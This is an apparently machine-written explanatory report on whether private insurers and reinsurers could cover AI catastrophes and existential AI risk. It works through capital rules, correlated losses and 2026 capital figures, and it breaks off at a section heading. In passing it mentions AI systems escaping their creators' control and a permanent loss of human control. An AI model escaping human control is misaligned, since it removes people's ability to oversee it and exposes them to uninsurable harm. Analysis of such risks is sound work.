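# Private insurance and reinsurance capacity for existential AI risk without government backstops

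## How insurers decide how much risk they can carry

Insurers collect small, certain payments from many people or firms and pay large sums to the few who suffer a loss. An insurer can promise only as much as its own funds and those of its backers can cover. Capacity is the amount of loss that insurers are able and willing to take on for a given risk. They have ample capacity for house fires and car crashes, but had too little for nuclear accidents and, after September 11, for terrorism. Governments provided backstops for those risks, committing public money to pay insured losses above the amount private parties carry.

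*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) notes that both experts and the industry warn of AI systems that could help bioterrorists, set off a financial meltdown or escape their creators' control. These systems come from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. How much of the resulting losses private money could cover without government support depends on rules that insurers already apply to hailstorms and hurricanes.

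### Following one dollar of loss

A policyholder pays the insurer a premium, which *Reinsurance Explained* (Bible, 2025) breaks into the claims the insurer expects to pay, its expenses and a profit margin. The policyholder covers the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays above that up to the limit, the most the policy will pay. For example, if a firm with a $1 million retention and a $10 million limit above it has to pay $15 million in damages, the firm pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the firm pays the last $4 million.

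If the firm does not have $4 million, the victims are not fully compensated. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it could owe, so the threat of owing them does not fully deter it. Trout, a research fellow at an AI insurance start-up, argues that a large enough catastrophe would put AI companies in this position and leave victims or taxpayers to bear the losses.

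A single hurricane can bring an insurer claims from a whole coastline at once. Insurers therefore buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. They usually buy it in layers, each covering losses between two amounts and carried by one party or group. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) describes an imaginary company, Coastal Homeowners, which keeps the first $100 million of losses from a catastrophe. Reinsurers carry the next $700 million. For losses between $800 million and $1 billion, reinsurers carry 40% and investors in a catastrophe bond carry 60%.

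In a hurricane that caused $1.1 billion in losses, Coastal Homeowners would pay the first $100 million. Reinsurers would pay $700 million and then $80 million more, and the bond investors would lose $120 million. The final $100 million is above every layer of coverage, so Coastal Homeowners would pay that too, for a total of $200 million.

The bond investors take on risk through a separate company set up for the purpose. It sells them bonds, holds their money in safe assets and passes on the insurer's premium as part of their interest. The investors get their money back unless a defined disaster occurs, in which case the money goes to the insurer. Reinsurers also pass on part of the risk they have accepted by buying reinsurance of their own. NAIC's *Reinsurance*, a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, calls this retrocession.

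Prices differ sharply from layer to layer. In Bible's example, a low layer that pays up to AUD 100 million might cost AUD 55 million a year, made up of AUD 40 million for expected losses, AUD 10 million as a loading for volatility and AUD 5 million for expenses and profit. The highest layer of a programme may cost only 2% of its limit, and nearly all of that is a return to the reinsurer's shareholders for putting their money at risk. The price of cover for rare disasters is therefore mostly a charge for the use of capital, which matters for AI because the losses in question are rare and very large.

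### Capital for a rare bad year

Capital, or surplus, is an insurer's assets minus its liabilities. Premiums cover an average year, and capital absorbs larger-than-expected losses. Insurers and their regulators have to decide how bad a year the capital should be able to absorb.

The European Union has put a number on it. The Solvency II Directive, which governs insurers in the EU, appears on EUR-Lex, the Union's database of law. Under its recital 64, insurers should hold enough capital that ruin occurs "no more often than once in every 200 cases". Put the other way round, an insurer should have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next twelve months. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* sets out the operative rule, Article 101. The requirement equals the value-at-risk of the insurer's own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year, which is the loss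 that the insurer should exceed in only one year out of 200. For existing business it covers only unexpected losses. Leaving aside falls in the value of investments and other risks that the rule also counts, the idea fits on one line:

capital needed = (1-in-200-year total of claims) − (expected total of claims)

If an insurer's capital falls below a lower minimum and the insurer cannot restore it quickly, the supervisor should withdraw its authorisation. A revised framework will apply from 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA (2026).

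Reinsurance reduces the capital an insurer needs, because the reinsurer has promised to pay part of the insurer's losses in a bad year. Bible, who works for the reinsurance arm of the broker Aon, gives figures for Australia, which has its own capital rules. In March 2025, Australian general insurers held AUD 33.9 billion of capital against a requirement of AUD 18.6 billion. Bible estimates that without their catastrophe reinsurance, the requirement would rise to AUD 57.1 billion, which is AUD 23.2 billion more than they held. That reinsurance cost them roughly AUD 2.5 billion in premiums for the year.

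Reinsurers can offer such terms because they spread their risks around the world. A reinsurer that covers both Sydney hailstorms and Florida hurricanes needs less capital than two separate companies would, but only because the losses are unrelated.

### Independent and correlated losses

A simple portfolio shows how much depends on it. An insurer sells n = 10,000 policies. Each has a probability p = 1% of suffering a loss of L = $1 million during the year. Whatever the connection between the policies, the expected total is:

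expected total = n × p × L = 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million

Suppose first that the losses are independent, so that a loss on one policy makes a loss on another neither more nor less likely. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is:

standard deviation = L × √(n × p × (1 − p)) = $1 million × √99 ≈ $9.95 million

With this many independent policies the total closely follows the bell curve, on which the 1-in-200 point lies 2.576 standard deviations above the average:

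1-in-200-year total ≈ $100 million + 2.576 × $9.95 million ≈ $126 million

The insurer needs about $26 million of capital above the expected loss, or about $2,600 per policy. The risk per policy falls as the insurer grows, so with a hundred times as many policies it would need a tenth as much capital for each one.

Now suppose that one cause triggers all 10,000 losses together. There is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that every policyholder claims. The expected total is still $100 million. But a 1-in-100 event is well inside a 1-in-200-year standard, so the insurer has to be ready for it:

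1-in-200-year total = n × L = 10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion

capital needed = $10 billion − $100 million = $9.9 billion

The correlated policies need roughly 380 times as much capital for the same expected loss. Selling more of them doesn't lower the capital needed for each, since every new policy adds almost $1 million to the requirement. If shareholders want 10% a year on their capital (an assumed round figure) and expenses are nil, an independent policy costs about $10,260 and a correlated one about $109,000, against an expected loss of $10,000. Few buyers would pay nearly 11 times their expected loss.

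Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but even a small correlation can greatly increase the risk. If ρ is the correlation between any two policies, the standard deviation is √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) times what it would be if the policies were independent. A correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a few years of claims data, raises it from about $10 million to about $100 million.

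The example also shows a weakness in the 1-in-200 standard. If the common cause had a 1 in 1,000 chance instead of 1 in 100, the 1-in-200-year total for this peril alone would be zero. The insurer could meet the standard with no capital for the peril and fail in the year it struck. Meeting a capital standard is therefore poor evidence that an insurer could pay for a disaster rarer than the standard covers.

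AI losses can be nearly independent of each other or strongly correlated. If one shop's chatbot misquotes a price, the loss has little to do with losses at other firms. But a flaw in a foundation model, a general model on which thousands of firms build their own products, could cause losses at all of them in the same week. When one cause produces losses on many policies at the same time, insurers call it accumulation. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few foundation models is the one genuinely new limit to insurability among them. Spreading policies across regions doesn't offer the usual protection, because firms in Sydney and Florida may be running the same model.

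### Berliner's nine criteria

Underwriters consider more than capital. Their usual checklist comes from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, which gives nine criteria in three groups. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) assesses generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and other content, against all nine. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, published it in October 2025. The table condenses its assessment.

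| Group | Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses occur by chance, at a rate insurers can identify | Hard to judge where nobody systematically validates the systems |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst case is manageable for insurers | Bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale; failures in health care or finance could threaten insurers' solvency |
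| Actuarial | Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Fines and large misinformation incidents could make it unusually high |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Losses are frequent enough to estimate and pool | Little data so far, but sufficient frequency likely in the medium term |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | The client does not know far more about the risk than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how clients manage them |
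| Market | Adequate premium | The price covers the cost and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes prices up, especially for small firms |
| Market | Acceptable limits | Cover is large enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

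In the summary they published alongside the Geneva Association's report, Jia and colleagues highlight three actuarial problems: excessive maximum possible losses, large average losses and information asymmetry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The report's text does not support this change, since the Geneva Association expects the frequency problem to ease.

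Information asymmetry harms insurers in two ways: clients take less care once they are covered (moral hazard), and the clients most likely to claim are the most eager to buy (adverse selection). There are already signs of adverse selection. Jia and colleagues draw on a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and demand was stronger among firms that used the technology often or had already suffered a severe failure.

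CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental of the failures, because the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what AI their clients are running. Insurers may be able to make progress here. Trout points out that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with an early nuclear power station, and considers the speed of technological change the more serious obstacle. But better information helps insurers set prices much more than it reduces the maximum possible loss. An insurer that knew exactly which model each of its 10,000 clients used would know the size of its accumulation and would still need the $9.9 billion.

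For the same reason, Berliner's list may understate the difficulty. It has no separate entry for independence between losses. Jia and colleagues observe that AI losses are more correlated and can spread quickly across clients and lines of insurance, but they don't give this point its own row. Leung and colleagues condense Berliner's criteria into six and include independence as one of them.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings inherently subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. It expects insurers to cover more as they learn, much as cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and very low limits. It assessed only the risks to commercial firms and left harms to society for separate study. Generative AI is therefore hard to reconcile with the criteria even when the losses considered are lawsuits, fines and outages.

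### Two sizes of loss

Discussions of AI risk often conflate two kinds of loss that are much larger than those everyday losses. From here on, an AI catastrophe means an AI-caused loss of tens of billions of dollars or more that leaves courts, markets and states working. Existential AI risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Losses from past disasters vary widely. Trout estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused roughly $10 billion in losses worldwide, just under the threshold, the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 some tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic roughly $16 trillion in the United States alone. The largest loss is more than a thousand times the smallest, so a market that could pay for one AI catastrophe might be unable to pay for a larger one.

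Still, the obstacle across that whole range is a shortage of money, which people know how to raise. Courts can decide who owes what, reinsurers and bondholders can pay their layers, and a government can borrow against future taxes. Schernberg (2026), in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, writes that insurers may be unable or unwilling to cover large, uncertain and correlated risks at prices customers can afford, and sees this as a case for government intervention. The argument applies to an AI catastrophe with little change. We can compare the loss with the available capital and ask who should cover the difference.

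No such comparison is possible for extinction. No claimant would be left to be paid, and no insurer, bondholder or treasury would be left to pay, so additional capital would not increase the cover. A permanent loss of human control might leave people alive, but insurance policies depend on courts to enforce them, and humans might no longer control the courts. Treating existential losses and payable disasters as the same can make an expensive but payable disaster look uninsurable, or lead people to mistake a working market in catastrophe cover for protection against the end of humanity.

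## The capital that insurers and reinsurers hold in 2026

Reinsurers worldwide held a record $800 billion or so of capital in mid-2026, according to the broker Aon. US property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars, businesses and legal liability, held about $1.3 trillion, though the two totals partly overlap. An AI catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars would be small compared with these totals, but insurers could lose only a fraction of this capital on one AI event and stay in business, because it also backs promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and much else.

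### Three counts of reinsurance capital

Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) reports in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* that Aon's total includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which is money from outside investors that backs reinsurance directly, for example through catastrophe bonds. The other $655 billion or so is traditional capital, which is reinsurers' own equity.

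Other firms arrive at lower totals. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted $648 billion at the end of 2025, according to its parent company, Gallagher (2026), and nearly $688 billion by mid-2026, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026). Mixides (2026), in *Dedicated reinsurance capital expected to hit record $705bn in 2026*, gives a joint estimate by the rating agency AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter. The table compares the estimates in billions of dollars. Figures marked ≈ are calculated by subtraction where the estimator published only two of the three.

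| Estimate | Date | Total | Traditional | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | End of 2025 | 785 | 649 | 136 |
| Aon | 31 March 2026 | 790 | 649 | 141 |
| Aon | 30 June 2026 | 800 | ≈655 | 144.5 |
| Gallagher Re | End of 2025 | 648 | ≈513 | 135 |
| Gallagher Re | Mid-2026 | 688 | ≈541 | 147 |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter | End of 2025 | 663 | 540 | ≈123 |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter | End of 2026 (projected) | 705 | 575 | 130 |

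At the end of 2025, Aon's total was $137 billion higher than Gallagher Re's, and traditional capital made up $136 billion of the gap. Aon adds up the equity of global reinsurers, while the other two estimates cover only "dedicated" reinsurance capital. Many of the largest reinsurers now also sell ordinary insurance, as AM Best points out, so part of their equity supports other business. Leaving that part out probably explains most of the difference. Aon and Gallagher Re nearly agree on the amount of outside investors' money, even though Gallagher Re excludes funds that back life, health and mortgage risks.

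Aon's wider count is the better measure of how much capital AI losses could consume. If a reinsurance group also sells cyber policies directly to companies, its whole equity has to absorb claims from both businesses. The narrower counts better indicate how much reinsurance other insurers could buy.

*New highs for traditional & alternative takes global reinsurer capital to record* (Gallin, 2026) reports that traditional capital rose by $49 billion in 2025, mainly because reinsurers kept their earnings. Traditional capital did not grow in the first quarter of 2026. *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) cites Aon's explanation that bond and share prices fell after war broke out in the Middle East in late February, which cancelled out strong underwriting results.

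### Adding primary insurers without counting twice

Primary insurers, which sell policies to the public and to firms, keep much of the risk themselves. US regulators publish the best figures on their capital. NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) reports a surplus of $1.27 trillion at the end of 2025, up from $734 billion in 2016. *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026), by the data firm Verisk and a trade association of insurers, reports that it had reached $1.30 trillion by mid-2026.

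Global figures are less complete. S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, stress-tested both primary insurers and reinsurers in May 2026. Libatique (2026), in *Global insurers retain capital in severe 1-in-250 catastrophe*, reports that the top 50 together held about $1 trillion.

Adding $800 billion, $1.3 trillion and $1 trillion to get an industry total of $3.1 trillion would count many dollars two or three times. Verisk's total includes reinsurers based in the United States and the American subsidiaries of foreign groups, whose equity may also be in Aon's total. S&P's 50 companies overlap with both.

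Ownership creates a second kind of double counting. If a parent insurer reports $10 billion of capital, including a $4 billion stake in a subsidiary that reports the same $4 billion, adding the two reports gives $14 billion, but only $10 billion can pay claims. US regulators call this stacking and adjust their total to remove it. Reinsurance within a group can also make capacity look larger than it is, because passing a loss from one subsidiary to another gives the group no more money to pay it. In 2025, US insurers took on $898 billion of premiums as reinsurance, 89% of it from affiliated companies.

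A reasonable estimate of the whole pool is therefore about $2 trillion, which is $800 billion of reinsurance capital plus $1.3 trillion of US surplus, rounded down because the two overlap. The overlap may be larger than the rounding allows, but the estimate also omits primary insurers outside the US unless they belong to a group that Aon counts.

Insurers' capital can also shrink without any disaster claims. US insurers' surplus fell by $77 billion, or 7%, in 2022, even though they earned $39 billion after tax. Falling investment values were probably the main cause, though dividends may have contributed. If an AI catastrophe also caused a stock market crash, insurers would have less capital just as the claims came in.

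### What the capital already backs

Insurers and reinsurers hold each dollar of capital against many policies at once. The catastrophe modeler Verisk simulates 100,000 possible years of natural disasters and adds up the insured losses in each. Verisk (2026) puts the worldwide average at $171 billion a year. The total reaches $309 billion in a 1-in-20 year, $477 billion in a 1-in-100 year and $606 billion in a 1-in-250 year. These figures cover all the natural perils that Verisk models, so losses from an extreme hurricane season would make up only part of a year's total.

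Verisk's regional figures show how far insurers depend on disasters not coinciding. The 1-in-250-year loss is $565 billion for North America, $128 billion for Europe, $100 billion for Latin America, $79 billion for Asia and $46 billion for Oceania. Those add up to $918 billion, but the worldwide 1-in-250-year loss is only $606 billion. The same capital backs all five regions, so if insurers paid out a large part of it after an AI failure, they would have less for a hurricane a month later.

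By the same logic, an insurer that adds a small AI portfolio to a large hurricane portfolio needs only a little more capital, because software failures have little to do with the weather. This advantage shrinks as the AI portfolio grows. Once the possible AI loss is as large as the possible hurricane loss, the AI portfolio needs substantial capital of its own.

An insurer has to pay valid claims of any kind until it runs out of money, and no rule reserves part of its capital for a particular risk such as hurricanes. Capital standards instead limit how much cover it can sell. Regulators in the European Union require enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, and rating agencies test for much rarer ones. S&P's strictest test uses a 99.99% confidence level, meaning that capital should fall short only once in 10,000 years. At the end of 2025, the 20 large reinsurers it tracks had 11% to spare at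 that level, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026). A reinsurer that uses up this margin can keep paying claims, but it risks a downgrade, and insurers are wary of buying long-term promises from a weakened company.

Reinsurers also cap what they can lose to any one kind of risk. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* (2026) estimates that a 1-in-250-year run of natural disasters would cost the same 20 companies 21% of their capital on average, even after they pass on about half of their exposure to others. Reinsurers know natural disasters better than any other peril, with long records and detailed models, so they are unlikely to risk as large a share of their capital on AI.

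Outside investors' money is even less flexible, because the holders of a hurricane bond owe nothing after an AI failure. Most of the $144.5 billion would therefore be unavailable for AI losses unless investors had agreed beforehand to cover them.

### What insurers paid in 2025

Recent disasters have used up very little of the reinsurers' capital. Guy Carpenter's *Reinsurance buyers experience market softening as reinsurers grow capital following strong returns* (2025) put insured catastrophe losses in 2025 at $121 billion, of which reinsurers bore 11%, or about $13 billion. Seven months later, its *Reinsurers’ lower share of catastrophe losses* (2026) lowered the total to $109 billion and raised the reinsurers' part to $14 billion, or 13%. Other firms' totals differ because they include different losses. Swiss Re's is $107 billion, and Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured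 Peril of the 21st Century* (2026) gives $127 billion. Guy Carpenter's $14 billion is less than 2% of the reinsurers' capital that Aon counted at the end of 2025.

In Guy Carpenter's series, reinsurers bore about 19% of insured catastrophe losses from 2017 to 2022 and about 12% from 2023 to 2025. Dyson (2026) traces the drop to 1 January 2023, when reinsurers raised their attachment points, the levels of loss at which they start to pay. Since then, primary insurers have kept most of the cost of ordinary storms, floods and fires.

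The reinsurers' 11% share for 2025 is a poor guide to how much of one enormous AI loss they would bear. The California wildfires of January 2025 caused about $40 billion of insured losses in one place at one time, and S&P's 20 reinsurers bore around 22% of that, compared with 13.5% of all the year's losses. A single large loss exceeds the amount an insurer retains and reaches the reinsured layers, whereas a hundred small losses may all fall within the retained amount.

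Recent years also haven't tested the capital severely. Losses in 2024, the costliest year in Guy Carpenter's series, were $147 billion, below Verisk's estimate for an average year. Verisk's estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, since S&P expects $105 billion to $140 billion in 2026 and Swiss Re's trend points to $148 billion. The industry was also lucky that no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States in 2025. *Global insured natural catastrophe losses reach $91bn in 9M'26, lowest since 2019* (Willard, 2026) reports from Aon's data that losses reached only $91 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

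### Three yardsticks for an AI loss

The pool of about $2 trillion is the most that insurers could pay. Paying it all would use up the capital of every company in the pool and leave homes, cars and hospitals without insurance, and no insurer would sell cover on those terms.

A more useful yardstick is the largest loss that one event could cause without bankrupting much of the industry. Nobody has measured this for AI, but figures for natural disasters allow three rough estimates.

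The first covers reinsurers alone. It assumes that they would put as much of their capital at risk for AI as they do for a 1-in-250-year run of natural disasters, and applies S&P's 21% to the two mid-2026 figures for traditional capital:

21% × $541 billion ≈ $114 billion

21% × $655 billion ≈ $138 billion

The second takes in primary insurers as well. S&P believes the sector could withstand industry-wide losses of more than $300 billion before the capital of its 20 reinsurers fell below the 99.99% level. Subtracting S&P's estimate of an ordinary year's natural disasters leaves room for an AI event of:

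$300 billion − ($105 billion to $140 billion) = $160 billion to $195 billion

The last assumes that insurers can survive the 1-in-100-year total in Verisk's model and that natural disasters cost an average amount in the year of the AI event:

$477 billion − $171 billion = $306 billion

Together these give a range of roughly $100 billion to $300 billion. S&P's forecasts for reinsurers' earnings are consistent with that range. S&P estimates that its 20 reinsurers could absorb $73 billion of losses before their capital fell, which is about what they expect to earn before tax in 2026 ($51 billion) plus what they have budgeted for catastrophes ($21.5 billion). If they bore a fifth of all losses, which is S&P's long-term estimate of their share, they would reach that limit when industry losses for the year reached about $365 billion.

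The ceiling could arguably be higher, because an insurer that falls below a rating agency's strictest level is still far from insolvent. In S&P's May test, most large insurers kept their rating category after a 1-in-250-year catastrophe. Using Verisk's 1-in-250-year total in the last calculation would raise the result to $435 billion. But insurers have priced natural disasters for decades and buy reinsurance for them. Reinsurance would cut a combined loss of $430 billion at the 50 most exposed companies to about $225 billion. Insurers could owe AI losses under policies they priced without accounting for AI, with much less reinsurance to cover them.

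The estimate that insurers might survive a loss of $100 billion to $300 billion also depends on claims spreading as widely as hurricane claims do, and on investments holding their value. If most of the loss fell on a few dozen insurers that specialise in cyber or liability cover, many of them could fail at well under $100 billion while the rest of the industry stayed healthy. Insurers would also agree to cover much less than they might survive.

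The best guide to how much capital the market might commit to AI risk is cyber insurance, the most comparable new peril, since one software flaw can also hit thousands of policyholders at once. S&P expects reinsurers to remain the main absorbers of large cyber accumulations and sees a wide gap between cyber losses and cover, but it gives no dollar total for either.

Recent growth in hurricane cover gives a rough idea of how much reinsurance a new peril could attract. Insurers based in Florida bought an estimated $5 billion to $7 billion of additional reinsurance at the mid-2026 renewals, according to an Aon study reported by Risk & Insurance. Reinsurers were competing hard for business then, and hurricanes are a familiar and well-modelled peril, so a new peril with little claims history would probably attract no more than that in its first seasons. The figure indicates only an order of magnitude,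 because it depends on how much Florida's insurers wanted to buy as well as on how much reinsurers would sell.

| Yardstick | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | About $2 trillion, including $800 billion of reinsurance capital | Insurers spend everything on one event and close |
| What one event could draw without mass insolvency | $100 billion to $300 billion | Claims spread widely, in an ordinary year for natural disasters and markets |
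| What the market might commit to a new peril | $5 billion to $7 billion | AI attracts as much new cover as Florida's insurers added at the mid-2026 renewals |

The total capital that insurers and reinsurers hold is roughly 300 to 400 times the amount that a new peril might attract. Most disagreements about whether private insurers "have the money" for an AI catastrophe arise because people have different amounts in mind.

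### Record capital and falling prices

Brokers would object that $5 billion to $7 billion is far too low for the 2026 market. Gallagher Re told reporters in September that reinsurers' main difficulty was now using their capital rather than finding it. Falling prices support this view. On 1 January 2026, when about half of the world's reinsurance is renewed, three brokers' indices of property catastrophe prices fell by 12%, 14.7% and 15%. At mid-year, US buyers obtained further cuts of 15% to 25%. The headline of Green (2026), *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*, points to another fall at the start of 2027. An executive at Aon told Global Reinsurance (2026) of "unprecedented levels of capacity in almost every line of business".

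Insurers and reinsurers that cut prices to put their capital to use should welcome a new kind of business. Global demand for reinsurance grew by more than 10% in the period to mid-2026, and the market met it easily. S&P also sees investors becoming more interested in casualty and cyber risks. Conditions may never have been better for a developer or an insurer seeking a few hundred million dollars of AI cover.

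The argument is much weaker for cover in the tens of billions. The steepest price cuts were for property catastrophe cover, where several profitable years have attracted competition. In Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026), Rob Newbold, the company's president of catastrophe modelling, warns that a quiet hurricane season can lead markets to behave as if the risk had eased. Even after the January cuts, property catastrophe prices were 50% above their 2018 low. Casualty reinsurance is closer to AI liability, and US prices for casualty cover that pays above a set loss fell by only 5% to 10% at mid-year.

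Reinsurers have conceded more readily on price than on terms. In January they mostly kept their high attachment points and, according to Gallagher Re's Lara Mowery, rejected some of the changes that buyers wanted. For AI the terms matter more than the price, because a cheap policy that excludes failures spreading through a shared model doesn't cover the loss that insurers fear most.

Reinsurers don't have to use extra capital to provide more cover. AM Best notes that they can also spend it on acquisitions, expand into other businesses or return it to shareholders. S&P's 20 companies returned more than $20 billion in 2025 through dividends and share buybacks. S&P also expects falling prices to make reinsurers less willing to take on catastrophe risk in 2027, which may reduce the supply of cover.

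The spare capital is also only a fraction of the record totals. If all reinsurers had the 11% margin that S&P found in its group, Aon's $655 billion of traditional capital would include about $72 billion beyond what the strictest rating test requires. That is a large sum, but it has to support every line of business. In the same briefing that described record capacity, Aon saw a growing need to move systemic cyber losses into separate covers. Reinsurers have plenty of capacity for risks they can spread, but large AI losses would be hard to spread for the same reason as large cyber losses.

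An abundant supply of reinsurance can also shrink quickly. In 2022 Hurricane Ian caused about $60 billion of damage, and Guy Carpenter put the year's insured catastrophe losses at $129 billion. The industry paid without a wave of insolvencies. At the next renewal, on 1 January 2023, reinsurers raised prices sharply and narrowed their cover, even though they had understood hurricane risk for decades. Reinsurers usually renew their contracts every year, so after an AI loss of similar size they might be able to pay all they owed but unwilling to cover AI again the following January.

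## What OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers can insure today

OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to the Financial Times, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount lower. $300 million is about 0.015% of the roughly $2 trillion that insurers and reinsurers hold. Reinsurers have record capital and are cutting prices to put it to use, but they and other insurers offer frontier AI developers very little coverage. Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from the policies they sell to other customers.

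### OpenAI's cover and Anthropic's settlement

A company that wants hundreds of millions of dollars in coverage seldom gets it from one insurer. Its broker usually combines policies from several insurers, each covering one layer of the loss. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured, so a developer would need at least six of them to reach $300 million.

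A single lawsuit can use up much of OpenAI's reported cover. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its self-driving software and awarded more than $240 million. An award of that size would use up 80% of OpenAI's cover. OpenAI is defending copyright suits from the New York Times and a group of authors, and a suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

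In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than OpenAI's insurance cover, to settle a copyright suit over pirated books used in training. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). CSIS describes the settlement as coming from the company's balance sheet, while EconoFact says that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money and that its exact share was unclear. A $300 million policy, paid in full, would have covered 20% of the settlement.

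Anthropic could afford the rest. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so the whole settlement comes to a little over 1% of its cash. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it no longer fits EconoFact's May description of AI companies as turning to venture funds and insurance because they had no other money.

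For losses of a few billion dollars, Anthropic's cash protects claimants far better than any insurance it could buy. That cash also exceeds the low end of the $100 billion to $300 billion that one event might draw from insurers without mass insolvency. But the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and none of its cash is set aside for victims. A catastrophe could drive away its customers and investors in the same month that claims arrived. Smaller developers don't have this much cash.

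### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the preliminary prospectus for its planned public share offering. The company filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and could still amend it. News reports soon gave different versions of the filing's warning about insurance. The headline of Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, continues by mentioning only the capacity of a single insurer. The summary above Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*, describes the potential risks as bigger than the insurance industry.

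Insurers routinely share a loss too large for one company, but sharing doesn't help if the loss exceeds what the whole industry can cover.

Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any one insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise. Separately, the company discloses that its own current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig.

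Anthropic's statement about its own policies is the better evidence, because the company knows what limits it has bought and what insurers refused to sell it. It has no special knowledge of the industry's total capital, and it gives no figure for the harm. Companies also have a legal reason to list remote dangers in a prospectus, since shareholders who lose money may later sue over risks the company left out.

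Whether Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is correct depends on what it means by capacity. If capacity is the money insurers hold, only a loss in the trillions would certainly exceed it. But the warning is too mild if capacity is the amount insurers are able and willing to take on, since OpenAI's cover suggests they were willing to insure one developer for only about $300 million, far less than any catastrophe would cost.

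The prospectus also refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but its sentence about insurers mentions only catastrophic incidents and would make little sense if applied to extinction.

### Captives

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can set money aside for its own losses, and some AI companies have considered doing this with investors' funds, according to EconoFact. A more formal way to do it is through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The parent supplies the captive's capital and pays it premiums, and the captive pays the parent's claims.

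Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive, which sells it a policy with a $500 million limit. A court then orders the developer to pay $2 billion:

captive pays $500 million + developer pays $1.5 billion = $2 billion of the developer's own money

The developer would have lost the same $2 billion without a captive. The policy moves risk from one company in the group to another and brings in no outside capital. A captive has no other clients to spread the risk across, so it needs capital for nearly the whole limit.

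Outside money comes in only if the captive buys reinsurance. If it kept the first $200 million and reinsured the other $300 million, the group's loss would fall to $1.7 billion. But the reinsurers would have to agree to take on $300 million of a frontier developer's risk, the same decision they and other insurers face when a developer asks for cover directly.

Firms still have good reasons to own captives. Reinsurers deal mainly with insurance companies, so a captive lets its parent buy from them directly. The parent keeps the profit in years with few claims, and it can show customers a policy when a contract requires one. Victims benefit mainly because money inside a regulated insurer is harder for the parent to spend on computer chips and may still be there if the parent goes bankrupt. A well-funded captive could therefore make a developer somewhat less judgment-proof.

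If a government made insurance compulsory, a developer allowed to comply through an insurer it owns (a captive) might do so without any outsider examining its systems or putting money at risk. A mutual insurer owned by several developers would at least spread one member's loss among the others.

### Specialist policies for developers and users

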